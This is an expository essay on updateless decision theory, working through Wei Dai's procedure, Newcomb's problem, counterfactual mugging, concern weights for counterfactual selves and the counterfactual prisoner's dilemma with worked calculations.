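# Updateless decision theory and concern for counterfactual selves

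## What updateless decision theory tells an agent to do

Updateless decision theory (UDT) is a theory of rational choice. Its central rule is that an agent should work out which complete plan of action looked best before it had observed anything, and then do whatever that plan prescribes for its current situation. Wei Dai published the first version on an online forum about reasoning, in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). He described it as combining ideas already under discussion there with a few of his own.

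An agent that follows this instruction chooses its plan as if it had ruled nothing out. Oddly, the plan may then require a sacrifice that benefits only a version of the agent that its later observations rule out. Such a version is a counterfactual self, the agent as it would have been if, say, a coin had landed the other way. Whether UDT contains a concern for counterfactual selves or reaches the same advice by another route depends on what it does with possibilities the agent has ruled out, so the calculation has to come first.

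### Expected utility, updating and policies

In Newcomb's problem, an agent faces two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque one holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor has already forecast the agent's choice and put the million in the opaque box if and only if it expected the agent to take that box alone. Its forecasts have been right 99 per cent of the time.

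The expected utility of an option is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. Utility here equals dollars. The two standard theories disagree about which probability to use for the million being there.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) judges an action by its expected value, given that one takes it. Taking only the opaque box is strong evidence that the million is inside, so that option is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Taking both boxes is strong evidence that the opaque box is empty, so that option is worth 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. An agent who follows EDT therefore takes only the opaque box.

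Causal decision theory (CDT) judges an action by what it would cause. The predictor has already filled the boxes, so nothing the agent does now can change their contents. If p is the probability that the million is there, taking one box has an expected value of $1,000,000p and taking both has an expected value of $1,000,000p + $1,000, so an agent following CDT takes both whatever p is. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, sum up the difference by saying that EDT picks the action with the best news value and CDT picks the action with the best causal effect.

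So far the agent has observed nothing that bears on the opaque box's contents. Suppose a trustworthy friend now looks into the box before the agent chooses and reports what is there. The agent's prior is the set of probabilities it held before the report, perhaps 0.6 for "full" and 0.4 for "empty". Updating means revising those probabilities in response to an observation. If the friend reports "empty", the agent sets the probability of "full" to zero and renormalises, which means scaling up the remaining probabilities so that they sum to one. Here, the probability of "empty" rises from 0.4 to 1.

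A policy is a rule that gives an action for every observation the agent might make. With two possible reports and two possible actions there are four policies, among them "one box if full, both if empty". Ordinary CDT and EDT are updateful theories, which means that an agent following them hears the report, revises its probabilities and then compares the two actions open to it. The wiki of LessWrong, the forum where Dai wrote, defines UDT by contrast with these theories. A UDT agent acts on the policy with the highest expected utility according to its prior beliefs.

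According to the same wiki, the motive for UDT is dynamic inconsistency, or having desires that conflict over time. Agents that follow CDT or EDT can face cases in which they would gladly bind themselves in advance to an action but would refuse to perform it when the moment came. UDT removes the conflict by having the agent act as it would have chosen to from the earlier standpoint.

### Dai's procedure

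Dai asks the reader to imagine being an AI, or more exactly its decision algorithm. The algorithm has access to its own source code, S, and to an input, X, a string of bits that contains all its memories and sensory data. It has to return an output string, Y. Answering "Run S" doesn't help, because the question is what S should be.

Returning Y instead of some other string affects abstract computations before it affects the physical world. Any program that calls S as a subroutine with input X will receive Y. Another program may instead call a different subroutine that always gives the same output as S, and that program will run differently too. Dai calls these effects logical consequences. The agent's output bears on a predictor in this way, because the forecast is itself a computation whose result varies with the result of S, even if no causal chain leads from the choice back to the forecast.

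The physical universe enters as one more program, with S running somewhere inside it. The agent may not know which program the universe corresponds to, so Dai equips it with a list of programs that it cares about, ⟨P1, P2, P3, …⟩. It also has a utility function U over lists of execution histories, ⟨E1, E2, E3, …⟩, where E1 is a full record of one way P1 might run, E2 the same for P2, and so on. When the input X arrives, the agent takes each possible output Y in turn. It looks inside the programs and forms a probability distribution, P_Y, over the lists of histories, meaning how likely the programs are to run in just those ways if S returns Y on input X. It then computes

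EU(Y) = Σ P_Y(⟨E1, E2, …⟩) × U(⟨E1, E2, …⟩),

with the sum running over all the lists, and returns the output Y* for which this figure is highest.

The distribution P_Y comes from what Dai calls a "mathematical intuition subroutine", which he acknowledges is a placeholder. No agent can deduce everything that follows from a program's text, and he had no account of how it should estimate the rest. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) examined a version that replaces intuition with proof, in which the agent searches for formal proofs that if its algorithm selects a given policy, then a given outcome follows. This version can fail when it evaluates a simple algorithm that provably never selects some policy. Because a false premise implies anything, the search can "prove" that the impossible policy leads to the best outcome on the list. Soares and Fallenstein concluded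 that no fully satisfactory formalisation existed. The discussion below needs only simple cases, in which everyone agrees on how the programs would run.

### Why nothing drops to zero

The procedure involves no updating. The agent uses the input X only to identify which calls to S inside the programs its present decision determines. It can safely ignore any programs on the list that never call S with X and do not otherwise depend on its output, but, in Dai's words, there is "no need to set the probabilities of those programs to 0 and renormalize".

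A calculation of the kind Dai had in mind shows why ignoring programs that would never supply the agent's input does no harm when its choice doesn't affect their contribution. Suppose three programs have weights 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and the agent receives an input that only the first two would ever supply. Output A yields 10 units of utility in the first program and nothing in the second, while output B yields nothing in the first and 8 in the second. Without updating, A scores 0.2 × 10 = 2 and B scores 0.3 × 8 = 2.4, plus whatever the third program contributes. If that contribution is the same for both outputs, it cannot change which scores higher. An agent that updates would remove the third program and double the other two weights to 0.4 and 0.6. It would get 4 for A and 4.8 for B, so it would also choose B.

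Now change one thing. Let the 0.5 program contain a predictor that works out what S would return on this input and pays 2 units if the answer is A. The agent's observations still rule that program out as a description of where it is. But its contribution now depends on the output, and A scores 2 + 0.5 × 2 = 3 against 2.4 for B. The updating agent, having deleted the program, still chooses B. All the disagreements between UDT and its updateful rivals over excluded possibilities have this shape, including counterfactual mugging, Dai's own first example, in which a predictor asks for money in one branch of a coin toss and pays out in the other. (A branch is one of the ways a case can unfold.)

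### The urn

Dai used an urn example to address the worry that UDT cannot learn because it never updates. The urn holds five red balls and five white ones. Someone draws the balls one at a time without putting them back, and before each draw the agent states a probability that the next ball will be red. The agent's score changes by the base-2 logarithm of that probability if the ball is red, and by the base-2 logarithm of one minus that probability if it is white. Logarithms of numbers below one are negative, so a perfect score is zero and a confident mistake lowers the score sharply.

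The world program's parameter is a number that encodes one of the 10! possible orders of drawing. The agent's input is the history of colours drawn so far. The agent gives every order equal weight and doesn't change those weights as it sees more draws.

Only the orders that begin with two reds call S with that history, so the agent's answer after two reds affects the score only in those orders. In three out of eight of them, the next ball is red. If the agent states probability p for red, its average gain on this draw is (3/8) log p + (5/8) log(1 − p), which is greatest at p = 3/8. A Bayesian who had updated on the two reds would state the same probability. The argument works for any history, and the best answer is always the number of red balls left divided by the number of balls left.

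Dai printed one run, in which the draws were red, red, white, white, red, red, red, white, white, white. The agent's stated probabilities of red were 0.5, 0.444, 0.375, 0.429, 0.5, 0.4, 0.25 and then zero for the last three draws. The final score was about −7.98. Every order gets this score under the best policy, because the 252 possible colour sequences are equally likely and the base-2 logarithm of 1/252 is about −7.98.

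By the last three answers, all the red balls are gone, and the agent is as certain as anyone could be that the next ball is white. The agent still gives the orders in which red balls remain as much weight as before in its calculation, but those orders no longer affect the result.

### From single outputs to whole mappings

To find good predictions for the urn, Dai suggested trying out whole functions from histories to predictions and comparing their average scores. His stated rule is narrower. It takes the one input that has arrived and looks for the best output to that input. McAllister, in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, set the rule out in this form, under the name UDT1:

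EU_X(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) × U(E).

Here E is a list of execution histories, and M is the mathematical intuition, which gives the probability of E if the algorithm returns Y on input X. For each pair of X and Y, these probabilities sum to one.

Dai later found a case in which the narrower rule goes wrong. Someone copies an agent and gives the copies the numbers 1 and 2. Each copy learns its own number and chooses option A or B without talking to the other. Each receives $10 if they choose differently and nothing if they choose alike.

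Under UDT1, copy 1 has to ask what its returning A would imply about the output of the same code on input 2. If it implies that copy 2 also returns A, then by symmetry returning B implies that copy 2 returns B, and both options look worthless. If it implies instead that copy 2 returns B, then by symmetry returning B implies that copy 2 returns A, and both options look worth $10. Copy 1 is then indifferent and might as well return A. But copy 2 reasons the same way and also returns A, so they get nothing.

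A designer could make the copies succeed under UDT1 by supplying an intuition that treats the numbers unequally, so that copy 1 assumes copy 2 will say B and copy 2 assumes copy 1 will say A. But this seems like writing the answer into the agent by hand, when a decision rule is supposed to find it.

The repair, which Dai named UDT1.1, is to choose the whole mapping from inputs to outputs at once. In McAllister's notation the agent considers every mapping f that it might be implementing and computes

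EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E),

where M(f, E) is the probability of the histories E if the algorithm implements f. It finds the mapping f* with the highest score, and on receiving X it returns f*(X). The input plays no part in the calculation. The agent uses it only at the end, to look up its entry. In the case of the two copies there are four mappings:

| Output on input 1 | Output on input 2 | Each copy receives |
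|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |
| B | B | $0 |

Two mappings tie for first place. Both copies run the same code and perform the same calculation, so they break the tie in the same way and choose the same mapping. Copy 1 then outputs its entry in that mapping and copy 2 outputs the other, so their outputs differ. This fix depends on the shared code, because agents with different programs might break the tie differently.

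LessWrong's wiki gives a variant in which the other party is a counterfactual self. An agent sees how a coin has landed and chooses between $10 and $20, but it gets nothing if it would have chosen differently had the coin landed the other way. A UDT1 agent can end up with $10. If its prior makes it 90 per cent sure that its counterpart would choose $10, and it treats that as fixed, then choosing $10 has an expected value of $9 and choosing $20 has an expected value of $2. A UDT1.1 agent compares whole mappings from coin results to choices, so it chooses "$20 either way" and gets $20.

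### Two changes to the usual calculation

"Do not update" and "choose a policy" can sound like two names for one idea. MacDermott and colleagues separate them with mechanised causal graphs, which are diagrams of cause and effect in which every variable has a second node for the mechanism that sets it. For the agent's decision, D, the mechanism is its decision rule, R, which fixes what it does given what it observes. The updateful theories compute the expected utility of each action in the light of the observations, Obs:

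EDT: E(U | D = d, Obs = o)

CDT: E(U | do(D = d), Obs = o)

The "do" marks an intervention, which sets a variable from outside and cuts it off from its usual causes. The updateless counterparts, E(U | R = r) and E(U | do(R = r)), replace the action with the rule and drop the observations. MacDermott and colleagues find that an agent needs both changes to act as it would have committed itself to act.

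We can try the changes one at a time on a blackmail case from Soares and Fallenstein. A blackmailer who can predict the agent perfectly has a computer virus that would cost each of them at least $150 million, and the agent can stop it by paying $100 million. The blackmailer releases the virus only if sure that the agent will pay. An agent using ordinary CDT that sees the virus released pays the $100 million to avoid losing at least $150 million.

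If the agent evaluates decision rules but still conditions on having seen the virus, the rule "pay" yields −100 and the rule "refuse" yields −150, so it pays. It also pays if it ignores the observation but still intervenes on the action alone. The virus then has some probability q of release that the action does not affect, so paying has an expected loss of 100q and refusing has an expected loss of 150q. The release depends on what the agent is evaluating only if the agent both evaluates rules and ignores the observation. In that case, the rule "pay" leads to the blackmail and a loss of 100, while under the rule "refuse" no virus appears and the agent loses nothing.

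UDT1 also makes both changes, though for only one entry of the rule at a time. It selects a single output rather than a whole rule, but the output of S on input X is one entry in the rule, and a predictor that models S is modelling that entry.

Updatelessness and the logical consequences that Dai's procedure relies on are also separate ideas within UDT, as Soares and Fallenstein point out. They trace the older idea, choosing among policies, to David Gauthier in 1994 and to Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne in 2004, and they note a similar proposal by Meacham in 2010. They illustrate logical consequences with a Prisoner's Dilemma between identical agents. Each agent gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. There is no observation to update on, so dropping updates changes nothing, and MacDermott and colleagues find that an updateless CDT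 agent still defects. An agent that treats both moves as outputs of one algorithm cooperates, even if it doesn't care what happens to its twin, because cooperating gets it 2 instead of 1.

### What the weights are

After seeing a fair coin land heads, an agent that follows UDT still multiplies its utilities in the tails branch by one half. That half is hard to call a belief about how the coin landed, because this agent, like the one at the urn, can be quite certain of what it has seen.

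Dai's wording leans towards treating the weights as preferences. *Towards a New Decision Theory* introduces the probability distribution over programs as a way to represent what the agent wants, available when its preferences about one program are independent of what happens in the others. The algebra can't settle whether the weights are probabilities or degrees of caring, because weight and utility enter only as a product. Halving a program's weight and doubling every utility in it leaves the agent's choices unchanged. But if the weight of one half on tails measures how much the agent cares about tails, it is strange that it matches the coin's chance, since an agent could presumably care about tails to any degree.

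Dai's *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* sets out rival readings of the weights. On one, some possible worlds are more real than others and the weights measure how real each is, though which worlds are more real seems arbitrary. On another, all possible worlds are real and the weights express how much one cares about each. *Terminal and Instrumental Beliefs* defends the second reading: someone who gives a biased coin a 90 per cent chance of heads cares nine times as much about the futures in which it lands heads. *Probabilities are not the right concept*, which builds on Dai among others, examines several definitions of probability, finds that none really works, and looks for a replacement. Whether the weights on excluded branches are beliefs, cares or neither matters a good deal for an agent asked to make a sacrifice for a self it knows does not exist.

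## Counterfactual mugging: paying for a reward in a branch that did not happen

Dai took the first example for his procedure from a puzzle posted on the same forum earlier that year. Nesov (2009), in *Counterfactual Mugging*, asks the reader to imagine a visit from Omega, a predictor that never lies and can work out what people would do in situations that don't arise. Omega says it has just tossed a fair coin, which landed tails, and so it is asking for $100. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have paid out $10,000, but only to someone who would have handed over the $100 on tails. Handing it over now changes nothing else. According to a comment under the post, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran had reported a version of the case, due to Korff, in 2007.

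Before the toss, heads and tails are equally likely. Someone who would pay loses $100 on tails and gains $10,000 on heads, so the ex ante (pre-observation) expected value of the policy of paying is 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950. Someone who would refuse gets nothing in either branch. After the coin lands tails, an agent that updates gives heads a probability of zero, so it values paying at −$100.

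Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* presents the problem as a short program, with heads and tails swapped and the agent starting with $100. If the agent would pay, it ends with nothing in the branch where it is asked to pay and $10,100 in the other, an average of $5,050. If it would refuse, it ends with $100 in both. The difference is again $4,950, provided that the agent inspects Omega's forecasting routine and finds the forecast accurate.

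Nesov rules out several ordinary reasons for paying. The person first hears of the deal after the coin has landed, so they couldn't have signed a contract with a third party beforehand, agreeing to lose $1,000 if they ever refused Omega. Such a contract would have made refusing cost more than paying. Omega will never come back, so paying can't build a reputation that brings in money later. A postscript addresses the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality. Nesov stipulates that the coin lands the same way in the overwhelming majority of those branches, so the payer can't point to many real people in other branches who receive $10,000.

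One reader of the post offered an everyday version. A company is selling tickets door to door at $100 each for a $10,000 prize, and only two are left when it reaches your house. You are out, so your friend Bob buys one for you, and it loses. Two other readers thought you would owe Bob $100, one of them because the ticket was worth $5,000 when he bought it. But you have reason to keep a friend's goodwill, and nothing in the story suggests that Bob would have kept the winnings if you were someone who wouldn't repay him. Omega is a stranger, and whether it would pay you on heads depended entirely on whether you would pay it on tails. Feeling that you owe Bob is therefore poor evidence about whether to pay Omega.

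The figure of $4,950 also depends on what else the prior contains. Another reader invented No-mega, an equally reliable being that gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. Suppose an agent expects to meet either No-mega, with probability p, or Omega, with probability 1 − p. A policy of paying Omega is worth $4,950 × (1 − p) and a policy of refusing is worth $10,000 × p, so paying is better only if p is below about 0.33. The agent can't set p to zero when it meets Omega, because that would be an update. A third reader replied that the prior should give about as much weight to a being that rewards payers as to one that rewards refusers, so the two roughly cancel. That seems right, but it means UDT's advice to pay depends on a judgement about which strange beings are likely, as well as on the coin.

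### What the weight on heads could be

UDT requires the agent to pay, but it leaves open why heads should still count for half once the agent has seen tails. Stastny (2023), in *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT*, writes that acting updatelessly means doing something that is, to a first approximation, bad by one's current lights. Stastny therefore asks what could lead someone who was not born a UDT agent to behave like one, and finds four motivations, which overlap, though not perfectly, with four readings of the theory's advice.

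The one-half probability of heads is most simply read as a belief that the agent declines to revise, but an agent following UDT doesn't bet as though it held that belief. *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* suggests that such a belief might be about which possible world is real or, if all of them are real, which one I am in. Either way, an agent that still thought heads as likely as tails after Omega reported tails should accept a bet that loses $10 on tails and wins $11 on heads. An agent following UDT turns this bet down, for the same reason that the agent at the urn ends up predicting the last balls correctly. The bet is offered only to someone who has seen tails, so accepting it never wins.

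On this reading, the one-half probability of heads must be an old belief that the agent has given up but still uses in its calculations. The agent need not care about its heads self. It may want money only for itself and value the policy as a gamble it would have liked to take. But this reading gives it no reason to spend money today based on a belief it no longer holds.

Dai leans towards reading the weights as a measure of how much the agent cares about each world. He argues in *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* that a prior is supposed to express total ignorance but has to favour some worlds over others, and any choice of which to favour looks arbitrary. Arbitrariness is easier to accept in a value than in a belief. One reader objected that people could then choose to care only about worlds in which their wishes come true. The reply was that people do in fact care about other worlds too,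 and want to make decisions that improve them.

If the weights are degrees of caring, the agent pays because it wants things to go well in the heads branch, even though it knows it is not in that branch. This is Stastny's second motivation, intrinsic preferences about counterfactual worlds.

To pay, an agent that cares about its heads self also needs a link between its act and Omega's forecast. A CDT agent keeps the $100 even if it cares about the heads branch exactly as much as the tails branch, because paying now does not cause the forecast, so it sees no way to help its heads self. EDT supplies a link because paying is evidence that Omega forecast payment. Timeless decision theory (TDT), Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that one should choose as if fixing the output of one's own algorithm wherever it runs, also supplies one. Stastny notes that EDT and TDT agents will pay if they have the right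 preferences about counterfactual worlds, with no change to their decision theory.

This works even for an agent "born into" the problem, whose first experience is Omega's request. But Stastny adds that the agent must give enough credence to the existence of a world in which it was born into the other branch. A footnote raises the question of whether caring about a world one believes exists really counts as caring about a counterfactual one. Nesov's postscript makes Stastny's condition hard to meet, and the importance of the other self's existence depends on the kind of coin.

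A third reading treats the advice as a standing commitment. An agent that wants to avoid dynamic inconsistency can't foresee every case of it, so it makes a general resolution to act as it would have wanted to commit itself to act, had it known of the case when it made the resolution. Stastny puts this motivation first. It requires only ordinary prudence and no concern for counterfactual selves, because the agent binds itself before the coin lands tails, when both outcomes are still possible and the self who might collect the $10,000 is one of its possible future selves.

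The appeal to a prior commitment gives an agent no reason to pay if it meets Omega before it has committed to anything. Dai's procedure doesn't depend on an earlier commitment, so an AI switched on halfway through Omega's speech would still pay. Commitments can lead followers of other theories to act much as a UDT agent would, with complications about timing, but they don't explain how a UDT agent decides.

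On the fourth reading, UDT is about how to design the algorithm S. A comment under *Towards a New Decision Theory* suggests the rule "do what my creator would want me to do". Suppose the creator had time to write a table listing the best output for every input S might receive. The creator would enter "give $100" for Omega's request, because that entry maximises the creator's expected utility at the time of writing. Nobody needs to care about a counterfactual self, because the creator chooses the entry before the coin is tossed and the algorithm only looks it up.

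Humans have no such table, so for them the same thought becomes an argument about character. A commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* asks you to imagine Omega arriving to apologise. It would have given you $10,000, but it simulated asking you for $100 and you refused. You would then wish you were the sort of person who pays. Since the apology and the request were equally likely, you should want to be that sort of person now, which means paying when asked. The reply was that Omega has already arrived and made the request, and that you can wish you had been a certain sort of person without having any reason to act like one after the chance to benefit has gone.

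Stastny's fourth motivation for adopting UDT is that one has rejected every alternative. CDT recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and EDT has awkward cases too. A more serious problem is that the updateful theories rely on anthropic reasoning, which draws conclusions about the world from the fact that one exists in it, or exists at a particular place in it. Combined with a decision theory, such reasoning can expose an agent to a Dutch book, a set of bets that each look acceptable but together guarantee a loss. Stastny thinks these problems provide most of the case for UDT. If so, an agent can accept UDT without caring about its heads self, and pay Omega because the theory requires it.

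The third motivation Stastny lists is doubt about whether one is real. Omega might make its forecast by simulating the agent as it hears the request, so an agent that hears the request can wonder whether it is the simulation. Let s be the probability it gives to this. Paying gains $10,000 for the person outside if the agent is the simulation, and costs $100 if it is not. The agent should therefore pay if s × $10,000 exceeds (1 − s) × $100, or if s is above about 0.0099. Even a follower of CDT can reason like this, because what the simulation does causes the forecast. The agent has to care about the person who collects the money, but that person really exists.

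Stastny points out several problems with the idea. It contradicts the stipulation that Omega is honest, because Omega tells the simulated agent that the coin landed tails when it didn't. Omega may also use a rough approximation of the agent instead of a full simulation, and the approximation might choose differently. Or Omega may simulate an agent that reasons the same way but has a different goal. If the real agent wants paperclips and the simulated one wants staplers, neither wants to benefit the other.

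Of these reasons for paying, only Stastny's second, which goes with reading the weights as care, requires concern for the heads self as a counterfactual self. An agent with any of these reasons would pay, so an observer can infer little about its motive from the payment.

### How much the heads branch has to count

Whatever the reason an agent gives weight to branches it knows did not happen, we can measure that weight with a number w from 0 to 1, called the concern weight. The agent multiplies utility in those branches by w. It behaves as full UDT recommends when w = 1 and like an ordinary updater when w = 0.

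Let G be the reward on heads, C the cost on tails, and a the accuracy of the predictor, meaning the probability that its forecast matches what the agent would do, whichever that is. The coin is fair and utility equals dollars. If the agent pays, it loses C in the tails branch. In the heads branch the predictor correctly forecasts payment with probability a and hands over G. The total is

½ × (−C) + w × ½ × aG.

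If the agent refuses, it loses nothing on tails, and on heads it receives G only if the predictor makes a mistake, which has probability 1 − a. The total is

w × ½ × (1 − a)G.

Subtracting the second from the first and doubling the result leaves w(2a − 1)G − C. The agent should therefore pay if and only if

w(2a − 1)G > C.

| Reward on heads | Cost on tails | Accuracy | Agent pays if w is above |
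|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $100 | 1 | 0.01 |
| $10,000 | $100 | 0.9 | 0.0125 |
| $10,000 | $100 | 0.6 | 0.05 |
| $101 | $100 | 1 | about 0.99 |

The factor 2a − 1 measures how much the forecast depends on what the agent would do. If the predictor guesses at random, the factor is zero and no amount of concern will make the agent pay. The factor is also zero, in effect, for a CDT agent that cares about its counterfactual self, because it treats the forecast as fixed whatever it does. Concern is multiplied by dependence, so an agent that lacks either one refuses, and an observer can't tell from the refusal alone which is missing.

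In Nesov's version, an agent that cares very little about the heads branch will still pay. Counting that branch at a fiftieth of its usual value is enough, since 0.02 × $10,000 is $200. Someone who thinks there is a one-in-fifty chance that excluded branches ought to count fully will also pay, if they treat that doubt like any other uncertainty and average over it. Willingness to give up $100 in the original case is therefore weak evidence for full UDT, since it may show only a small doubt about updating.

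The last row of the table is Dai's variant, which he raised in a later discussion. With a reward of $101 and a cost of $100, the policy of paying is worth only 50 cents ex ante. An agent with w = 1 still pays, but one that discounts the heads branch by even 2 per cent refuses. Paying also requires a very accurate predictor. Even with w = 1, the accuracy has to be above about 0.995, so an agent following full UDT refuses if the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time.

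Dai was replying to a proposal that reinterprets updating as indifference to what happens in worlds where the agent doesn't exist as a conscious observer, rather than as ruling those worlds out as impossible. He agreed that complete indifference looked wrong, but asked whether one might still care somewhat, only less, about such worlds or just about the version of oneself in them. He felt he had to take this possibility seriously because full updatelessness seemed to him hard to reconcile with selfish values.

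He mentioned two forms that partial concern might take. In the simpler one, a single discount, expressed by w, applies to everything in an excluded branch. In the other, the utility function has two parts. The part that concerns other people is updateless, and the part that concerns oneself changes as one makes observations. The agent's choice can differ between the two forms, depending on how it would use the money. Suppose w is 0.5 and Omega offers the $101 deal. If the agent would spend the money on a holiday, it refuses under either form. If it would give the money to a hospital, it refuses under the first form but pays under the second, because patients in the heads branch count in full.

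The second form seems closer to how people feel. It is rather strange to make sacrifices for good fortune one never had, but not to wish that strangers would have been all right if things had gone otherwise. Still, neither form gives the agent the stability that motivates UDT. Before the toss, nothing is discounted because no branch has been excluded, so an agent with w = 0.5 would bind itself to pay for any reward above $100. After tails, it is willing to pay only for rewards above $200. For every reward between the two, it wants to commit itself to a payment that it will later want to avoid. At w = 0.1 the conflict covers rewards from $100 to $1,000, and at w = 0 it covers every reward above $100. Partial concern reduces the inconsistency but doesn't remove it, at least for money the agent wants for itself.

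### A card game with no Omega

In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) give a card game that they describe as equivalent to counterfactual mugging. Two ordinary people could play it, which suggests that the puzzle does not depend entirely on an impossible predictor.

Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be High or Low. She may show it to Bob or keep it hidden. Bob then states a probability p that the card is High. Alice loses p² dollars whichever card she draws. Bob loses p² dollars if the card is Low and (1 − p)² dollars if it is High. If Bob thinks there is a probability q that the card is High, his expected loss is (1 − q)p² + q(1 − p)², which is smallest at p = q, so he does best to state what he believes. Alice wants him to think High is as unlikely as possible. They play only once, and Bob sits in the next room and can't see her face, but he is good at reasoning about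 how she plays.

Suppose Alice draws Low. If she shows the card, Bob says 0 and she loses nothing, the best possible result. But if her policy is to show only a Low card, Bob can infer that a hidden card is High, so when she draws High he says 1 and she loses a dollar. That policy costs her 50 cents on average. If she always hides the card, Bob learns nothing, says 1/2, and she loses 25 cents every time. Always showing the card, or showing only a High card, also lets Bob work out which card she has and costs her 50 cents on average.

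Hiding a Low card is equivalent to paying Omega. It costs Alice 25 cents that she could have saved, and it helps her only in the branch where she drew High, by reducing her loss from a dollar to 25 cents. If Bob reasons perfectly, the cost is 25 cents and the gain is 75, so by the formula w must be above one third. That threshold is more than thirty times the one in Nesov's version, yet hiding the card seems the more natural choice, because card players know that someone who shows only their bad hands gives away the good ones.

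This may be because real players play more than one round, so a habit of secrecy helps them later. That reason doesn't apply to a single round, but Alice still knows the rules before the deal and can choose a strategy then, whereas Nesov's victim has had no chance to think about Omega. Demski and Garrabrant themselves warn that UDT makes sense only if the earlier self could foresee every situation that might come up. Alice's earlier self could do this, but in Nesov's case one has to ask what an earlier self would have chosen about a game it had never heard of.

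The card game removes the supernatural predictor and makes paying look like good strategy, whereas in Nesov's version it looks like giving money away to benefit a self who doesn't exist. It doesn't settle what Alice should do if she has made no plan before seeing her Low card and cares only about the money she will actually lose.

### The case for refusing

The argument for keeping the $100 is that the coin landed tails, so paying will bring no benefit and refusing leaves you $100 better off. Someone who refuses can accept that they would have missed out on $10,000 if the coin had landed heads, but say that this has no bearing on what to do now. Repeating the point therefore doesn't answer them. Nesov found this argument tempting. His post, written for a forum whose members liked to say that rational agents should win, ends by asking whether giving up $100 for a purely counterfactual benefit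 is "an example of winning".

The comparison with Newcomb's problem also helps the case for refusing to pay. In Newcomb's problem, people who act as though they had committed themselves to taking one box nearly always find a million dollars in it, so they end up richer in the world they live in. In Omega's game, people who act as though they had committed themselves to paying end up poorer in that world. Someone can therefore accept the argument for taking one box and consistently refuse to pay Omega.

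DiGiovanni gives the position its fullest defence in *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (2024). He agrees that someone who can commit to paying before the coin toss should do so, because committing is then the best available action. But someone who made no commitment must still decide after the coin has landed, and DiGiovanni sees no motivation for deciding as if from an ex ante standpoint that one no longer occupies. In his view, the world in which the coin landed the other way "simply doesn't exist". Apart from any argument about bets, he finds it intuitive that one should base decisions on how likely the actual world is to be one way or the other and on what one's decision can influence.

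Refusal looks even better when the stakes are higher. Readers of *Counterfactual Mugging* soon proposed a version in which Omega asks the agent to murder fifteen people, and would have given it invaluable knowledge if the coin had landed heads. One reader said that they would do it. Another thought it more likely that they had gone mad than that a trustworthy Omega was making such a request. That is a sensible reply, but others pointed out that it avoids the question. Only the ratio of loss to reward matters in the formula, so an agent that pays $100 for a chance at $10,000 should also accept a terrible loss if the reward on heads would have been a hundred times as good. Many people who would willingly pay $100 would balk at this. Some of them may not fully trust Omega. Others may have been willing to pay only because $100 isn't much to lose, which would make the original case a weak test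 for them.

Each side accuses the other of begging the question. The refuser objects to the claim that paying does better on average, because that average includes the heads branch, which did not happen. Using the average to show that this branch matters assumes that it should count, which is the point in dispute.

Defenders of paying object that "but I know the coin landed tails" is circular in the same way. It supports refusing only if one should decide by what one now knows about the coin, which restates the updateful premise. They add that people who discuss the case are planning how to make decisions before they have met Omega or any coin has landed, and that paying is the better policy from that position. They also argue that the tails branch can't be considered by itself, because without heads it is a different case, in which a stranger asks for $100 for no reason.

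The refuser can grant nearly all of this. Someone who thinks ahead has good reason to commit now to paying in future muggings, but that reason doesn't apply to a person who is already facing Omega and has never thought about the matter. The argument also assumes only that the coin could have landed heads, which the refuser never denied.

I think both charges of circularity are fair. The expected value of paying depends on w, and the two sides disagree about w, so a calculation that assumes one side's value won't persuade the other. DiGiovanni more or less concedes this when he says he can't call someone wrong for taking it as a basic principle that decisions should be optimal according to the prior. A better test would be a case in which refusing leaves the agent poorer however the coin lands, so that even someone who doesn't care about their counterfactual selves would have reason to regret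 refusing. Members of the forum have devised such a case, in which Omega asks for the money in both branches.

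## A mugging in both branches: when indifference costs every version of the agent

Chris Leong came up with the two-sided case in December 2019, while reviewing the arguments for paying Omega and finding fault with each. A forum member called cousin_it came up with it independently. In Leong's *The Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma* (2019), Omega, a perfect predictor, tosses a coin and tells you how it landed. Whatever the result, it asks you for $100. It then pays you $10,000 if it predicts that you would have paid had the coin landed the other way.

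The version on LessWrong's wiki adds that Omega forecasts what you would have done on hearing the other result. The agent in the forecast has therefore observed something different, and the rules allow it to choose differently. If we call the agent that hears "heads" the heads self and the one that hears "tails" the tails self, the payoffs are as follows.

| | Tails self would pay | Tails self would refuse |
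|---|---|---|
| **Heads self would pay** | $9,900 each | Heads self −$100, tails self $10,000 |
| **Heads self would refuse** | Heads self $10,000, tails self −$100 | $0 each |

Each self is $100 better off refusing, whatever the other would do, but both do better if both would pay than if both would refuse. This has the structure of a Prisoner's Dilemma, except that only one of the players exists, so if the coin lands heads, nobody collects the tails self's payoff.

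Suppose an agent doesn't care about its counterfactual self and treats that self's choice as settled and independent of its own. The agent hears that the coin landed heads. If Omega predicted that the agent would have paid on tails, the agent gets $10,000 by refusing and $9,900 by paying. If Omega predicted that it would have refused, the agent gets nothing by refusing and loses $100 by paying. So it refuses. It would have reasoned the same way on tails, and Omega knows this, so the agent gets nothing however the coin lands. An agent following UDT compares whole policies. Always paying yields $9,900 on either result, paying on only one result yields $4,950 on average, and never paying yields nothing, so the agent always pays.

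In the one-sided mugging, the refuser could point out that refusing left them richer in the only world there is, but that defence is not available here. Someone who refuses on heads could still collect $10,000 if they would have paid on tails, but that policy loses $100 if the coin lands tails. And a person who refuses on heads because they care only about the branch they are in has the same reason to refuse on tails, so Omega won't believe that they would have paid.

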